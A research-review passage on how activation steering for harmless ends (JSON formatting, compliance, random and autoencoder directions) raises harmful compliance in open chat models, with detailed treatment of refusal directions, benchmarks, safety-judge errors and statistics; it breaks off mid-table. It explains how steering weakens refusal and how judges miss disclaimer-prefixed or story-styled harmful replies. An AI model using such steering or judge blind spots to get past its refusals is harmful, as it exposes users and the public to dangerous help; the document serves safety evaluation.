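# Measuring whether activation steering makes language models unsafe: harmful compliance, over-refusal and selectivity

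## Activation steering, refusal, and how a steered model can become unsafe

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. The model's weights, the parameters learned in training, stay the same. Because the technique needs little data and no retraining, developers use it to make a model more concise, more agreeable or better at keeping to a required format. The added vector can also have unintended effects, including changing whether the model refuses harmful requests.

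Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, built a vector to make Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from 2023, answer in JSON, a text format that other programs can parse. The examples they used to build it concerned formatting and had nothing to do with safety. On a test of formatting instructions, the vector raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%. They then sent the model 400 plainly worded harmful requests. The unsteered model gave harmful answers to 0% of them and the steered model to 11.5%, or 46 requests. The later conference version of the paper reports the same kind of loss of safety from vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning.

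### What steering adds, and where

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as a numerical code for the token. Each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any point as the sum of the starting code and the outputs of all the layers so far. Later layers receive the outputs of earlier ones through the stream, which does no computing of its own. The stream has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

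An activation, in the sense that matters here, is this list at one place in the computation. Two coordinates give the place: the layer, meaning how far up the stack, and the token position, meaning which token in the text. Steering alters the list by ordinary vector addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer and token position. The steering vector v has as many entries as h and gives the direction of the push, while the multiplier α sets its strength. The result, h′, replaces h, and the model continues computing from there. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour that v represents, and a negative α pushes it away. When α is zero, the model runs as normal, which provides the unsteered baseline. A change in behaviour is hard to interpret unless researchers measure it against this baseline on the same prompts.

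Adding a vector at a single layer can have wide effects. Elhage and colleagues point out that information added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer actively deletes it. The vector is therefore part of the input to every later layer, including any whose output affects refusal.

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect of changing α. One of its vectors targets corrigibility, a model's willingness to let its developers change it. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with α at 1, and 0.45 with α at −1. Human readers and a second language model both rated the text as worse at larger strengths.

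Values of α from different studies are hard to compare. Panickssery and colleagues add the raw vector without scaling it. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, scale every vector to length one and then apply a correction for the layer, so the same α can change activations by different amounts in the two studies. Ong and colleagues also steer the user's prompt, while Panickssery and colleagues steer only the positions after it. Xiong and colleagues recompute the strength of the JSON vector at each position, adding just enough to bring the activation to the level typical of prompts that explicitly ask for JSON.

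### Where steering vectors come from

Most of the vectors in the safety literature are differences in means. The simplest form of the idea comes from Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023). In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, they ran a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one activation from the other. When they steered GPT-2-XL, an early language model, at the best layer with a vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt, more than 90% of its continuations discussed weddings, compared with about 2% without steering.

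One pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, because the two differ in more ways than the intended one. Panickssery and colleagues therefore average over hundreds of pairs, a method they call contrastive activation addition. Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question, ending once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the opposite answer:

v = average over all pairs of [h(answer showing the behaviour) − h(opposite answer)]

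Anything the two members of a pair share cancels out. The remainder should represent the behaviour, but it also includes anything else that regularly differs between the two sides. The procedure takes less than five minutes on one GPU. Xiong and colleagues made their JSON vector similarly, from pairs of requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON. They took the approach from a 2024 paper on output formats, *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, which moved steering from broad qualities such as sentiment and style to hard constraints on the output.

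A sparse autoencoder yields directions without contrasting pairs. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which may be active at once. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) explains that this limit encourages each feature to match one recognisable concept, such as Python programming. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, which can serve as v. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) describes a variant in which some researchers fix the feature's value at a multiple of its highest level in the training data instead of adding the vector. Autoencoder features appeal to developers because they can read what each one stands for, but it is doubtful that a readable label brings better control. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, left these features out of their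 comparison of steering methods, citing evidence that they steer less well than simpler directions and often fail to isolate refusal.

Developers can also learn a vector by optimisation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces this to work from 2022 that started from random vectors and adjusted them step by step until the model produced a chosen sentence. Goyal and Daumé tested newer methods, including one that trains a classifier to distinguish the activations of wanted and unwanted examples, then uses the classifier's weights as v. Another adjusts v directly until the model becomes likely to produce the example responses. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, compared learned vectors for refusal with a difference in means. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with a cosine similarity (1 for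 identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) between 0.10 and 0.42. Yet at the same layer they had nearly the same effect and worked through largely the same connections inside the model, with an overlap of roughly 90% or more.

Random directions serve as a control. A researcher draws the entries of v at random, scales the vector to a standard length and adds it to the model's activations like any other steering vector. Because the vector represents no particular concept, any effect comes from disturbing the activations.

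How harmless that disturbance appears depends on how it is measured. Ong and colleagues had a judge (a language model that grades responses) score 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. Random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, whereas the median significant side effect of a real steering vector was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The conference version of *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that random steering alone raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Both results can hold, because an average over mostly ordinary prompts can barely move while some refusals fail. Ong and colleagues kept the strength within the range where the text stays sound, and only 16 of their 96 prompts were borderline-harmful. Korznikov and colleagues sent only harmful requests and counted every unsafe answer. A fair test of a steering vector therefore needs to compare it with a random vector of equal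 strength, as well as with the unsteered baseline, to separate the effect of its direction from the effect of any push of that strength.

### Refusal training and the refusal direction

After a chat model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further on example conversations and on people's judgements of its answers, so that it answers ordinary requests and refuses harmful ones. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that the result is brittle, because refusal training suppresses the model's unsafe abilities without erasing them. A steered model can therefore give a harmful answer without any new knowledge if steering stops it from refusing.

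Whether a request is harmful leaves a clear trace in the activations. To find it, researchers apply the difference in means to two sets of requests:

r = average h over harmful requests − average h over harmless requests

The vector r is the refusal direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found that refusal depends heavily on this one direction in all 13 open chat models studied.

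The name is slightly stronger than the formula justifies, because the formula compares harmful requests with harmless ones, not refusals with answers. As a result, r might track the recognition of harm more than the decision to refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) accordingly calls the same difference a harmfulness direction and tests separately whether moving along it changes refusal.

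There is also more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals over safety, missing abilities and overly vague requests. The directions are distinct, though the safety-related ones are closer to one another than to the rest. Steering with any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. A single refusal direction is therefore a usable simplification for measuring side effects, although it doesn't fully explain how refusal works.

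It also suggests a simple way that steering for a harmless purpose could do damage. Suppose that each request gets a score for how far its activation lies along the refusal direction, and that the model refuses when the score is above some threshold. A harmful request's safety margin is the distance between its score and the threshold. Adding αv shifts the scores of all requests, and if v points partly against the refusal direction, the margin shrinks. A vector that points partly along the refusal direction raises the scores and can push harmless requests over the threshold. On this picture, a model whose margins have shrunk may still refuse blatant requests, which started well above the threshold, but comply with harmful requests that started just above it.

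### Who steers and who attacks

The danger depends on who controls the vector and on what users send. In ordinary use, a developer steers a model for a harmless purpose, and some users make harmful requests, but they make them directly. The 46 harmful answers from the JSON-steered model are examples of this case.

Under prompt attack, the developer and the purpose are the same, but some users attempt jailbreaks by rewording a harmful request or wrapping it in other text to get it past the refusal training. In the version Xiong and colleagues test, these attackers can only send text and read the replies, so they cannot see the activations or alter the vector. They need not know that the developer is steering the model.

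In hostile steering, an adversary chooses the vector to make the model unsafe. This requires access to the model's internals, which anyone has if the weights are public. The size of the resulting loss of safety is poor evidence of what a well-meaning developer risks. Much of the earlier work on steering and refusal took the adversary's point of view. The following sections cover side effects, which arise in ordinary use and under prompt attack.

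Direct harmful requests and jailbreak attacks need separate tests, because a vector can pass one and fail the other. Goyal and Daumé steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The models largely kept refusing direct harmful requests and retained their general abilities, but jailbreak attacks succeeded substantially more often, which a test using only direct requests would have missed.

### The four outcomes

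A request is harmful or harmless, and the model refuses it or answers it. That leaves four outcomes, two of them errors.

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Correct refusal | Harmful compliance, which the harmful-compliance rate counts |
| **Harmless request** | False refusal, which the false-refusal rate counts | Correct answer |

The harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Researchers often call it the attack success rate, even when the requests are direct and use no jailbreak. Xiong and colleagues use that name for both direct requests and jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé measure the rate in two ways, by counting replies that contain no refusal phrase and by using a classifier to detect harmful content. The two measures can disagree because a reply may contain neither a refusal phrase nor harmful content.

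The false-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, and a high rate is called over-refusal. Pseudo-harmful prompts, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, are the most sensitive test for it. Goyal and Daumé give the example of someone who asks how to make a realistic prop knife for a play.

Each rate's denominator is the total of its own row, so neither rate can be calculated from the other. A model that refuses every request has a harmful-compliance rate of 0% but is useless. Changes in either rate are given in percentage points relative to the unsteered baseline. For example, the JSON vector raised harmful compliance by 11.5 points.

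A shift between cells is a side effect if it is not part of the target effect, the change the developer wanted. A vector against over-refusal is meant to move harmless requests from refused to answered, so only the harmful requests that move with them are a side effect. For a JSON vector, movement in either row is unintended. Selectivity is the degree to which steering changes the target behaviour and nothing else. It covers both rows and abilities that the table leaves out, such as arithmetic and general knowledge.

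Strong steering can turn the output into nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor an answer. Li and colleagues give their judge a third label for such replies, while Korznikov and colleagues count them as safe. If nonsense counts as safe, a vector can lower the measured harmful-compliance rate by making the model incoherent, without making it refuse any requests.

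## Harmful compliance: what counts and how the rate is measured

When a researcher sends a model N harmful requests and a judge labels each response, the harmful-compliance rate is:

C(α) = (1/N) × [J(r₁) + J(r₂) + … + J(r_N)]

Here r₁ to r_N are the responses at steering strength α, and J is 1 for a response that the judge labels harmful and 0 for any other. The change from the unsteered baseline is:

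ΔC = C(α) − C(0)

Goyal and Daumé subtract the baseline in the same way for every property they test. This subtraction matters because baselines vary so much. The models that Korznikov and colleagues steered had answered none of 100 harmful requests before steering, so their rates after steering equal the increase over the baseline. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, combined direct requests with six kinds of jailbreak attack. On that mixture, their unsteered Qwen2.5-7B already gave harmful answers 24.5% of the time, so the steered model's 35.0% is a rise of 10.5 percentage points.

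### The sets of harmful requests

Most steering studies take their requests from a few public benchmarks. The largest, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), contains 510 harmful tasks, of which 400 are text only and 110 include an image. Of the text tasks, 200 are short, self-contained requests, 100 ask for copyrighted material, and 100 come with background text that makes the request specific. The topics come from the usage policies of four AI companies and range from cybercrime to harassment. A single rate over all 400 text tasks therefore combines how often a model helps with crimes and how often it reproduces copyrighted material, and steering may not affect both equally.

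*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is smaller and more evenly spread across categories. It contains 100 harmful requests in ten categories, a little over half of them newly written. Each is paired with a harmless request on the same topic, so researchers can check whether a model refuses because the request is harmful or merely because of its topic. Korznikov and colleagues, Li and Kasneci, and Cheng and colleagues all use the harmful half.

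The 313 requests in StrongREJECT test whether a model's harmful answers are useful. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, chose requests that a model can satisfy only with specific harmful information, so vague or empty answers are easy to spot. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) spreads 440 requests evenly over 44 narrow categories, so it is well suited to finding particular topics on which a model fails to refuse. An average over ten broad categories can hide these failures.

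*XSTest* (2023) mainly tests over-refusal, using 250 harmless prompts that look harmful. It also includes 200 unsafe requests with similar wording, which show whether a model that now refuses less often still distinguishes unsafe requests from harmless ones.

Some requests used to test for harmful compliance are not harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 requests from a large jailbreak study in which ordinary models had complied with 31% to 52% of the requests exactly as worded. One request asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of ten requests on political topics, they found that one clearly violated the relevant company policy, seven were borderline and two broke no rule. Unsteered models answer such requests anyway, which inflates the baseline compliance rate and leaves steering less room to show an effect.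 Even a good benchmark is not enough on its own to judge a model's safety, because safety benchmarks moved in opposite directions in an audit of fine-tuning discussed later.

### The judges

The judge that needs the least compute is a list of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot". A response that contains none of them counts as compliance. A second option is a trained classifier, which is a language model fine-tuned to label responses. The HarmBench classifier labels whether a response carries out the particular harmful task, while Llama Guard 2 is a general safety filter. A third option is to give an ordinary language model written instructions for judging, as Korznikov and colleagues did with Qwen3-8B.

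Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 200 responses to jailbreak prompts and 100 harmless examples from XSTest. Three experts labelled the jailbreak responses and agreed about 95% of the time. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) later tested four judges on 100 responses from the same collection, half of them harmful.

| Judge | Tested by | Agreement with human labels | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed |
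|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | Chao and colleagues | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | Chao and colleagues | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | Chao and colleagues | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Chao and colleagues | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 with instructions | Chao and colleagues | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B with instructions | Chao and colleagues | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |
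| ShieldGemma | Eiras and colleagues | 70% | 10% | 50% |
| HarmBench classifier | Eiras and colleagues | 83% | 22% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Eiras and colleagues | 92% | 12% | 4% |
| WildGuard | Eiras and colleagues | 93% | 12% | 2% |

Phrase matching does badly because it flags nearly two-thirds of the harmless responses. It is also sensitive to response length. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the limit on generated tokens alone can shift the measured rate by up to 30%, and they fixed the limit at 512 for their benchmark. This is especially a problem for steering, because a vector that makes answers shorter or longer could change the rate without changing whether the model complies with harmful requests.

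The false-alarm figures in the table would be lower on ordinary data, because the harmless responses in these tests include many that are hard to tell from harmful ones. Most responses to direct requests are plain refusals, which any judge can recognise. But steering can produce more responses that are hard to classify, and then a judge's false alarms will rise with the steering strength.

Graded rubrics replace the yes-or-no label with a score. The StrongREJECT judge scores responses to forbidden requests from 0 to 1 by how much useful information they give. Souly and colleagues found that older scoring methods rate jailbreaks as much more effective than human judges do. Part of the reason is that a jailbroken model often becomes less capable, so it complies but gives a poor answer.

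Turning graded scores into a rate requires a cut-off, and researchers choose different ones. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses the most lenient cut-off possible on StrongREJECT, counting any score above 0 as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of judge errors, requires a score above 0.5, so a response that scores 0.3 counts as harmful only in the first study. The steering study also uses a second benchmark, HEx-PHI, which has a five-point scale. There it applies the strictest cut-off and counts only the top score.

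### One name for several quantities

The term "attack success rate" covers several measurements. Li and Kasneci use it for the share of harmful requests that draw an unsafe response, as judged by StrongREJECT. Cheng and colleagues use it for the share of responses that are not refusals, and they apply it to harmless requests too. When they steer a model to refuse ordinary instructions, a low attack success rate means the model refused many harmless requests, which is over-refusal.

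*OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for repairing steering vectors, computes attack success as one minus the refusal rate on 320 direct requests from HarmBench. However, it judges responses with the HarmBench classifier, which detects harmful content, not refusals. "Refusal" could therefore mean two things, and the resulting rates can differ considerably. If it means any response that the classifier does not flag, the result is an ordinary harmful-compliance rate, despite the imprecise wording. If it means an actual refusal, every evasive, irrelevant or garbled response also counts as a successful attack.

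The baseline rate can vary between experiments even when the definition of harmful compliance stays the same. Aravindan and colleagues report rates of 28.7% and 32.5% for the unsteered Qwen2.5-7B in two experiments, each using 320 direct requests from HarmBench. That is a difference of about 12 requests, and a steering effect of three or four points would be about as large.

Goyal and Daumé avoid ambiguity by calling their phrase-matching measure a "compliance rate" and their Llama Guard 2 measure a "harm score". If the compliance rate rises much more than the harm score, the model has stopped refusing without giving much harmful help.

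### Responses that are hard to classify

Steered models often produce responses that are hard to classify as refusal or compliance. Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with a sparse-autoencoder feature for brand identity and found that the model sometimes opened with a disclaimer, then gave the harmful content in full. Their judge is instructed to ignore disclaimers, but phrase matching could score the same response as a refusal.

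Some language-model judges make this mistake as well. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added a short refusal to the start of each of 300 harmful replies and left the harmful text unchanged. GPT-4o-mini then labelled as safe 19.9% of the replies it had previously labelled unsafe, correctly. The figure was 8.3% for Llama Guard 4 and 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Taking the majority of three verdicts lowered GPT-4o-mini's error rate only to 18.2%, so most of its errors were systematic. Telling the same model to grade only the usable harmful content and disregard tone lowered the rate to 1.7%, although the original instructions had already included a warning about refusals followed by harmful detail. Steering can produce responses of this form, so a judge with this weakness will undercount harm in the steered model while scoring the baseline correctly.

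Studies differ in how they count partial help. The human labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a five-point scale and counted everything from the middle score upwards as harmful, including incomplete instructions with heavy caveats. They also counted content that would not work in practice, as long as the model attempted to comply. Souly and colleagues instead rate how useful the answer is. Their approach is better for estimating the danger to the public, but the first is better for testing whether steering has weakened refusal, because a model that gives unworkable instructions has still not refused.

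A response can also be harmless without being a refusal. For example, the model may change the subject or discuss the topic in general terms. Mazeika and colleagues' screening test for judges includes random harmless paragraphs, refusals that turn into compliance, and harmful answers to a different request. Many earlier classifiers failed on these simple cases.

The harmful compliance rate can depend heavily on the rule used to count responses. In this invented example, a steered model receives 100 harmful requests and gives the responses below. The first rule counts every response without a refusal phrase as harmful compliance. The second counts any response with harmful content and treats incoherent text as safe. The third, a strict rubric, counts only complete harmful answers.

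| Type of response | Number | Counted by phrase matching | Counted by content | Counted by strict rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal phrase, then a complete harmful answer | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Complete harmful answer | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Partial harmful help | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Harmless text without a refusal | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Incoherent text | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
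| **Harmful-compliance rate** | **100** | **24%** | **18%** | **14%** |

The same 100 responses give rates of 24%, 18% and 14%. Counting every response that isn't a plain refusal would give 30%. Phrase matching misses six harmful answers and wrongly counts twelve harmless responses, but these errors partly cancel, so its rate is closer to the content rule's than 18 errors would suggest.

### Incoherent output

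When strong steering makes some output incoherent, the way that output is counted can determine whether the measured rate of harmful compliance rises or falls. Suppose the researcher in the example increases the steering strength and gets 28 refusals, 12 complete harmful answers and 60 pieces of gibberish. Phrase matching counts the gibberish as compliance, so the rate rises from 24% to 72%. Under the content rule, the rate falls from 18% to 12%. If the researcher counts only coherent responses, the rate under the content rule rises from 19% (18 of 93) to 30% (12 of 40).

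Korznikov and colleagues count nonsense as safe, which is reasonable for estimating harm because nonsense doesn't help anyone commit a crime. When they steered Falcon3-7B with random vectors, the harmful compliance rate rose to 3% at a moderate strength, then fell as the output degenerated.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* also scores responses for coherence, and counts a response as harmful only if it passes a coherence cut-off. The paper cautions that a low rate may reflect broken output instead of safe behaviour. Reporting the rate among coherent responses alone can also mislead. The requests that still get coherent responses at high steering strength may differ from the rest, so the comparison with the baseline no longer covers the same requests. The clearest report gives the refused, harmful and incoherent shares separately at each strength. Measuring selectivity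 also involves choosing a strength at which the model still works.

### How judge errors distort the change

A judge's errors affect the measured rate in a predictable way. Chouldechova and colleagues set out the relation. Let p be the true harmful-compliance rate, t the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and f the share of other responses that it wrongly flags. On average:

measured rate = t × p + f × (1 − p)

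If t and f are the same with and without steering, subtracting the baseline removes part of the error:

measured change = (t − f) × true change

Chao and colleagues found that the HarmBench classifier flags 87.3% of harmful responses (t = 0.873) and 26.8% of harmless ones (f = 0.268). At those rates, a true rise of 10 points in harmful compliance would appear as a rise of about 6, so the classifier would understate the increase but still show its direction correctly.

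The problem is more serious when steering changes t or f. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the systems, so the measured rates are 46% and 60% even though the systems are equally safe. In a steering study, the two systems are the same model with and without the vector, and the vector may well change how responses read.

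Eiras and colleagues tested how style affects safety judges by having a language model rewrite the test responses in three styles. Human annotators confirmed that almost none had changed in harmfulness. When the responses were rewritten as stories, the HarmBench classifier missed 18 of the 50 harmful ones (36%), up from 6 (12%). WildGuard's misses rose from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 missed no more than before but flagged more harmless responses. Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges, which is somewhat reassuring for steering vectors that only tidy an answer's layout. With vectors that induce a persona or a literary voice, the measured rate of harmful compliance could fall even though only the prose had changed.

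The worst results for safety judges come from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which compares four of them with 6,642 human labels. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the judges' accuracy was close to 50%, about what guessing would achieve. On plain requests to Llama-3.1-8B, the HarmBench classifier was right only 45% of the time. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests they gave the same wrong label.

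Those figures cover only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged, which excluded the obvious refusals, so they don't show that judges misread half of all responses. Some of the responses also came from attacks that try thousands of variations of a request, and each variation gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless response by mistake. Human labellers found 5,205 of the 6,642 flagged responses (78%) harmless. In a similar check on steered output, Korznikov and colleagues drew one flagged response for each of 100 requests, and people found only 6 of the 100 harmless. The two checks used different judges on different kinds of response, so the second is more relevant to steering.

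Korznikov and colleagues did not check the responses that their judge passed as safe, so the number of missed harmful answers is unknown and they treat their rate as a lower bound. *A Coin Flip for Safety* does not check these responses either. It proposes multiplying the measured rate by the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful, which removes false alarms but does not add back the missed harmful answers. Hand-labelling a sample of both flagged and passed responses, with and without steering, would supply all the terms of the formula.

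Judges often disagree about the same replies. Zhou and colleagues ran eight judges, including a phrase matcher, on 600 replies, and all eight agreed on only 55.5% of them. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that unfold over several turns, reports that two newer judges gave attack success rates about 30% apart for the same models. Changes of a few points can therefore be compared across studies only if the studies used the same judge and the same cut-off.

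### Sampling error

Even with a perfect judge, the measured rate is uncertain because only a limited number of requests are tested. A model that gives no harmful answers to 100 requests may still have a true rate of about 3%, since a model with that rate has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of giving none. In general, zero harmful answers to N requests is compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 3/N. Xiong and colleagues used 400 requests, so the zero harmful answers from their unsteered model are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%. Their JSON-steered model gave 46 harmful answers, which corresponds to a true rate of roughly 9% to 15%, well above that limit.

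Smaller studies can miss small increases in harmful compliance. Because the steered and unsteered models receive the same requests, the right test is a paired one, which considers only the requests whose label changed and checks whether more became harmful than became safe. Zhou and colleagues use such a test, McNemar's, to compare a judge's verdicts. If five requests turn harmful under steering and none turns safe, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about 6% of the time, and it takes six to get below the customary 5%. On a benchmark of 100 requests, a rise of less than six points from a baseline of zero is therefore not statistically significant.

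Testing more vectors does not remove this limit. Korznikov and colleagues tested 1,000 vectors on 100 requests, but the resulting 100,000 responses are not independent trials, because models comply with some requests much more often than others. Under random steering, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 13% of requests about fraud and 0.1% of those about economic harm. Its average of 4.6% therefore depends on which 100 requests the benchmark contains.

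If all 100,000 responses were independent, the margin of error around 4.6% would be about 0.13 percentage points. But if the rates for individual requests have a standard deviation of 8 points, an invented but plausible figure, the margin with 100 requests is about 1.6 points, twelve times as wide, and adding more vectors would not narrow it. A researcher can estimate the margin soundly by resampling whole requests, keeping all the responses to each one together, and by resampling whole vectors too if the conclusion is about vectors in general.

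Compliance can also be measured over many vectors on a single request. In their first experiment, Korznikov and colleagues tried 1,000 random vectors on one request, and at the greatest steering strength 18% of them made Llama-3.1-8B comply. This rate does not measure how many requests a typical vector would make the model comply with.

The measured rate also depends on the number of attempts per request. Many studies, including that of Korznikov and colleagues, have the model always choose its most likely next token, so each request has one fixed response. Deployed models often choose tokens partly at random. If each attempt has probability p of producing a harmful answer, a user who asks K times has a 1 − (1 − p)^K chance of getting at least one. A request with p at 1% will usually count as safe in a single trial, but Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that the chance reaches 98% with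 392 attempts. They found published comparisons that set a best-of-many rate for one method against a single-attempt rate for another, which makes the first method look better even if the two are equally effective.

### Mean and worst case

A study that tests several vectors or attacks can report the average or the highest rate of harmful compliance. Li and Kasneci report both, across three steered behaviours and seven kinds of request. For Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised the mean from 1.5% to 12.5% and the worst case from 4.7% to 51.2%. The mean describes a typical combination of vector and request type, while the worst case applies when a developer has picked the wrong vector and users have found the attack that works best with it.

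The gap is as wide among sparse-autoencoder features. The 1,000 features that Korznikov and colleagues tested had an average rate of 4.6%, but steering with the worst one, which represents modal verbs, made the model comply with 35 of the 100 requests. A developer who plans to use one particular vector needs that vector's own rate, which can't be read from either the average or the worst case. For a company that lets customers steer with any feature, the worst case is the relevant figure, since someone will eventually choose that feature.

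The highest of many measurements is also partly due to luck. If all 1,000 features had the same true rate of 4.6%, the highest score would still be about 13 out of 100. The observed 35 is far above that, so some features really are more dangerous than others. But the top feature's true rate is probably somewhat below 35%, because luck on these 100 requests helped it rank first. A fair estimate would require testing the feature again on requests that weren't used to select it.

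## How much harmful compliance rises when models are steered for harmless ends

In published tests, steering with vectors that have a harmless purpose, or no purpose, increased compliance with direct harmful requests by between almost nothing and 36.5 percentage points. Much of that spread comes from differences in the kind of vector tested.

### Random directions and autoencoder features

Korznikov and colleagues made the broadest search, with 1,000 random directions and 1,000 sparse-autoencoder features. They tried the random directions on open models from four families, with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The features all come from one autoencoder, which the interpretability company Goodfire trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, so the feature results cover only one layer of one model. They added the steering vector at every token of the request and the reply. They first compared layers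 and strengths using one dangerous request, then fixed a moderate strength and sent all 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, none of which the unsteered models had answered.

When steered with random directions, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time on the full set of 100 requests, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 3.8% of the time.

Refusal failed most often when the researchers steered the middle layers, and much less often when they steered late ones. The effect of steering strength is harder to predict. Harmful compliance peaks at a different strength in each model before the text becomes incoherent, so a strength that proved safe on one model may not be safe on another.

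The figures also differ between versions of the paper. Harmful compliance under random steering was 2–27% in the first version, from September 2025, and is 1–13% in the February 2026 revision. The earlier tests on the full set of requests used vectors longer than a typical activation at the steered layer, and the overall rates were 17% for Llama-3-8B and 10% for Qwen2.5-7B. The revised tests use shorter vectors, which is closer to how a careful developer would steer, and replace Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B.

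In both versions, the top of the range matches the rate for the most vulnerable category of request, which is malware in the first (27%) and fraud in the second (13%). The overall rates of about 4% to 5% summarize the revised results better. The revision still has a few inconsistencies. One caption lists overall rates of 4.5% to 5.6% where the text has 4.6%, and another repeats the first version's count of 668 features instead of the newer count of 353.

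That count is the number of autoencoder features that broke refusal on at least five of the 100 requests. On the same model, 387 of 1,000 random directions did so. The comparison is rough because the two sets were applied at slightly different layers, but it doesn't suggest that features are more dangerous than random directions. In the first version of their paper, Korznikov and colleagues called features worse by two to four points, based on a single request. Their conference abstract now describes the harmful potential of the two as comparable. A developer who steers with a feature because its label looks innocent therefore takes about the same risk as one who steers with a random direction.

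The risk varies widely across features. Of the 1,000 features, 817 broke refusal on at least one request, and the worst broke it on 35. The other 183 broke it on none. If every feature had carried the average risk of 4.6%, no more than about nine would have broken it on none.

A short safety test would not reliably show which features make a model comply with harmful requests. When steering with a feature made the model comply with a harmful request in one category, the chance that it would do the same for a random request from another category was often close to the ordinary rate. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that screening every feature in advance is impractical. Their evidence supports equally well the narrower conclusion that a developer who has chosen one vector needs to test it on many requests of many kinds.

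They also tried the brand-identity feature through Goodfire's public interface, at its default settings, and published five of the model's harmful answers. They chose this feature because it did badly in the main test. The examples show that the failure can occur in a commercial product, but not how often it does.

Steering a model to answer in a particular language is a more practical use than steering it in a random direction. One of the paper's co-authors reports results for language steering in a post also called *Rogue Scalpel*. With difference-in-means vectors, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 12.4% of requests when steered towards Russian, 9.9% towards Turkish, 2.4% towards French and 0.9% towards Arabic. The co-author suspects that this order is specific to the model, and part of it could also come from the judge if it is less accurate in some languages. Even so, the rate of harmful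 answers differed more than tenfold between vectors built in the same way for the same kind of purpose.

### Compliance and JSON vectors

Xiong and colleagues began with two published methods that a developer might use. The first produces a compliance vector, intended to stop a model from refusing harmless requests. They took 100 harmless instructions, paired each with a refusing and a complying reply, and extracted the main direction along which the activations differed. The second produces the JSON vector described at the start of the report. They applied both methods to three open models and sent the models the 400 text requests from HarmBench. They sent the requests first directly and then through CoP, an automated attack in which a language model keeps rewriting a request in response to the target's replies. The HarmBench classifier judged the answers.

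| Model | Steering | Harmful compliance, direct requests | Harmful compliance, CoP attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 0% | 77% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Compliance | 16% | 94.25% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | JSON | 11.5% | 88.75% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 2% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Compliance | 38.5% | 81.25% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | JSON | 20% | 79.5% |
| Gemma-7B-it | None | 3.25% | 71% |
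| Gemma-7B-it | Compliance | 25.5% | 93.5% |
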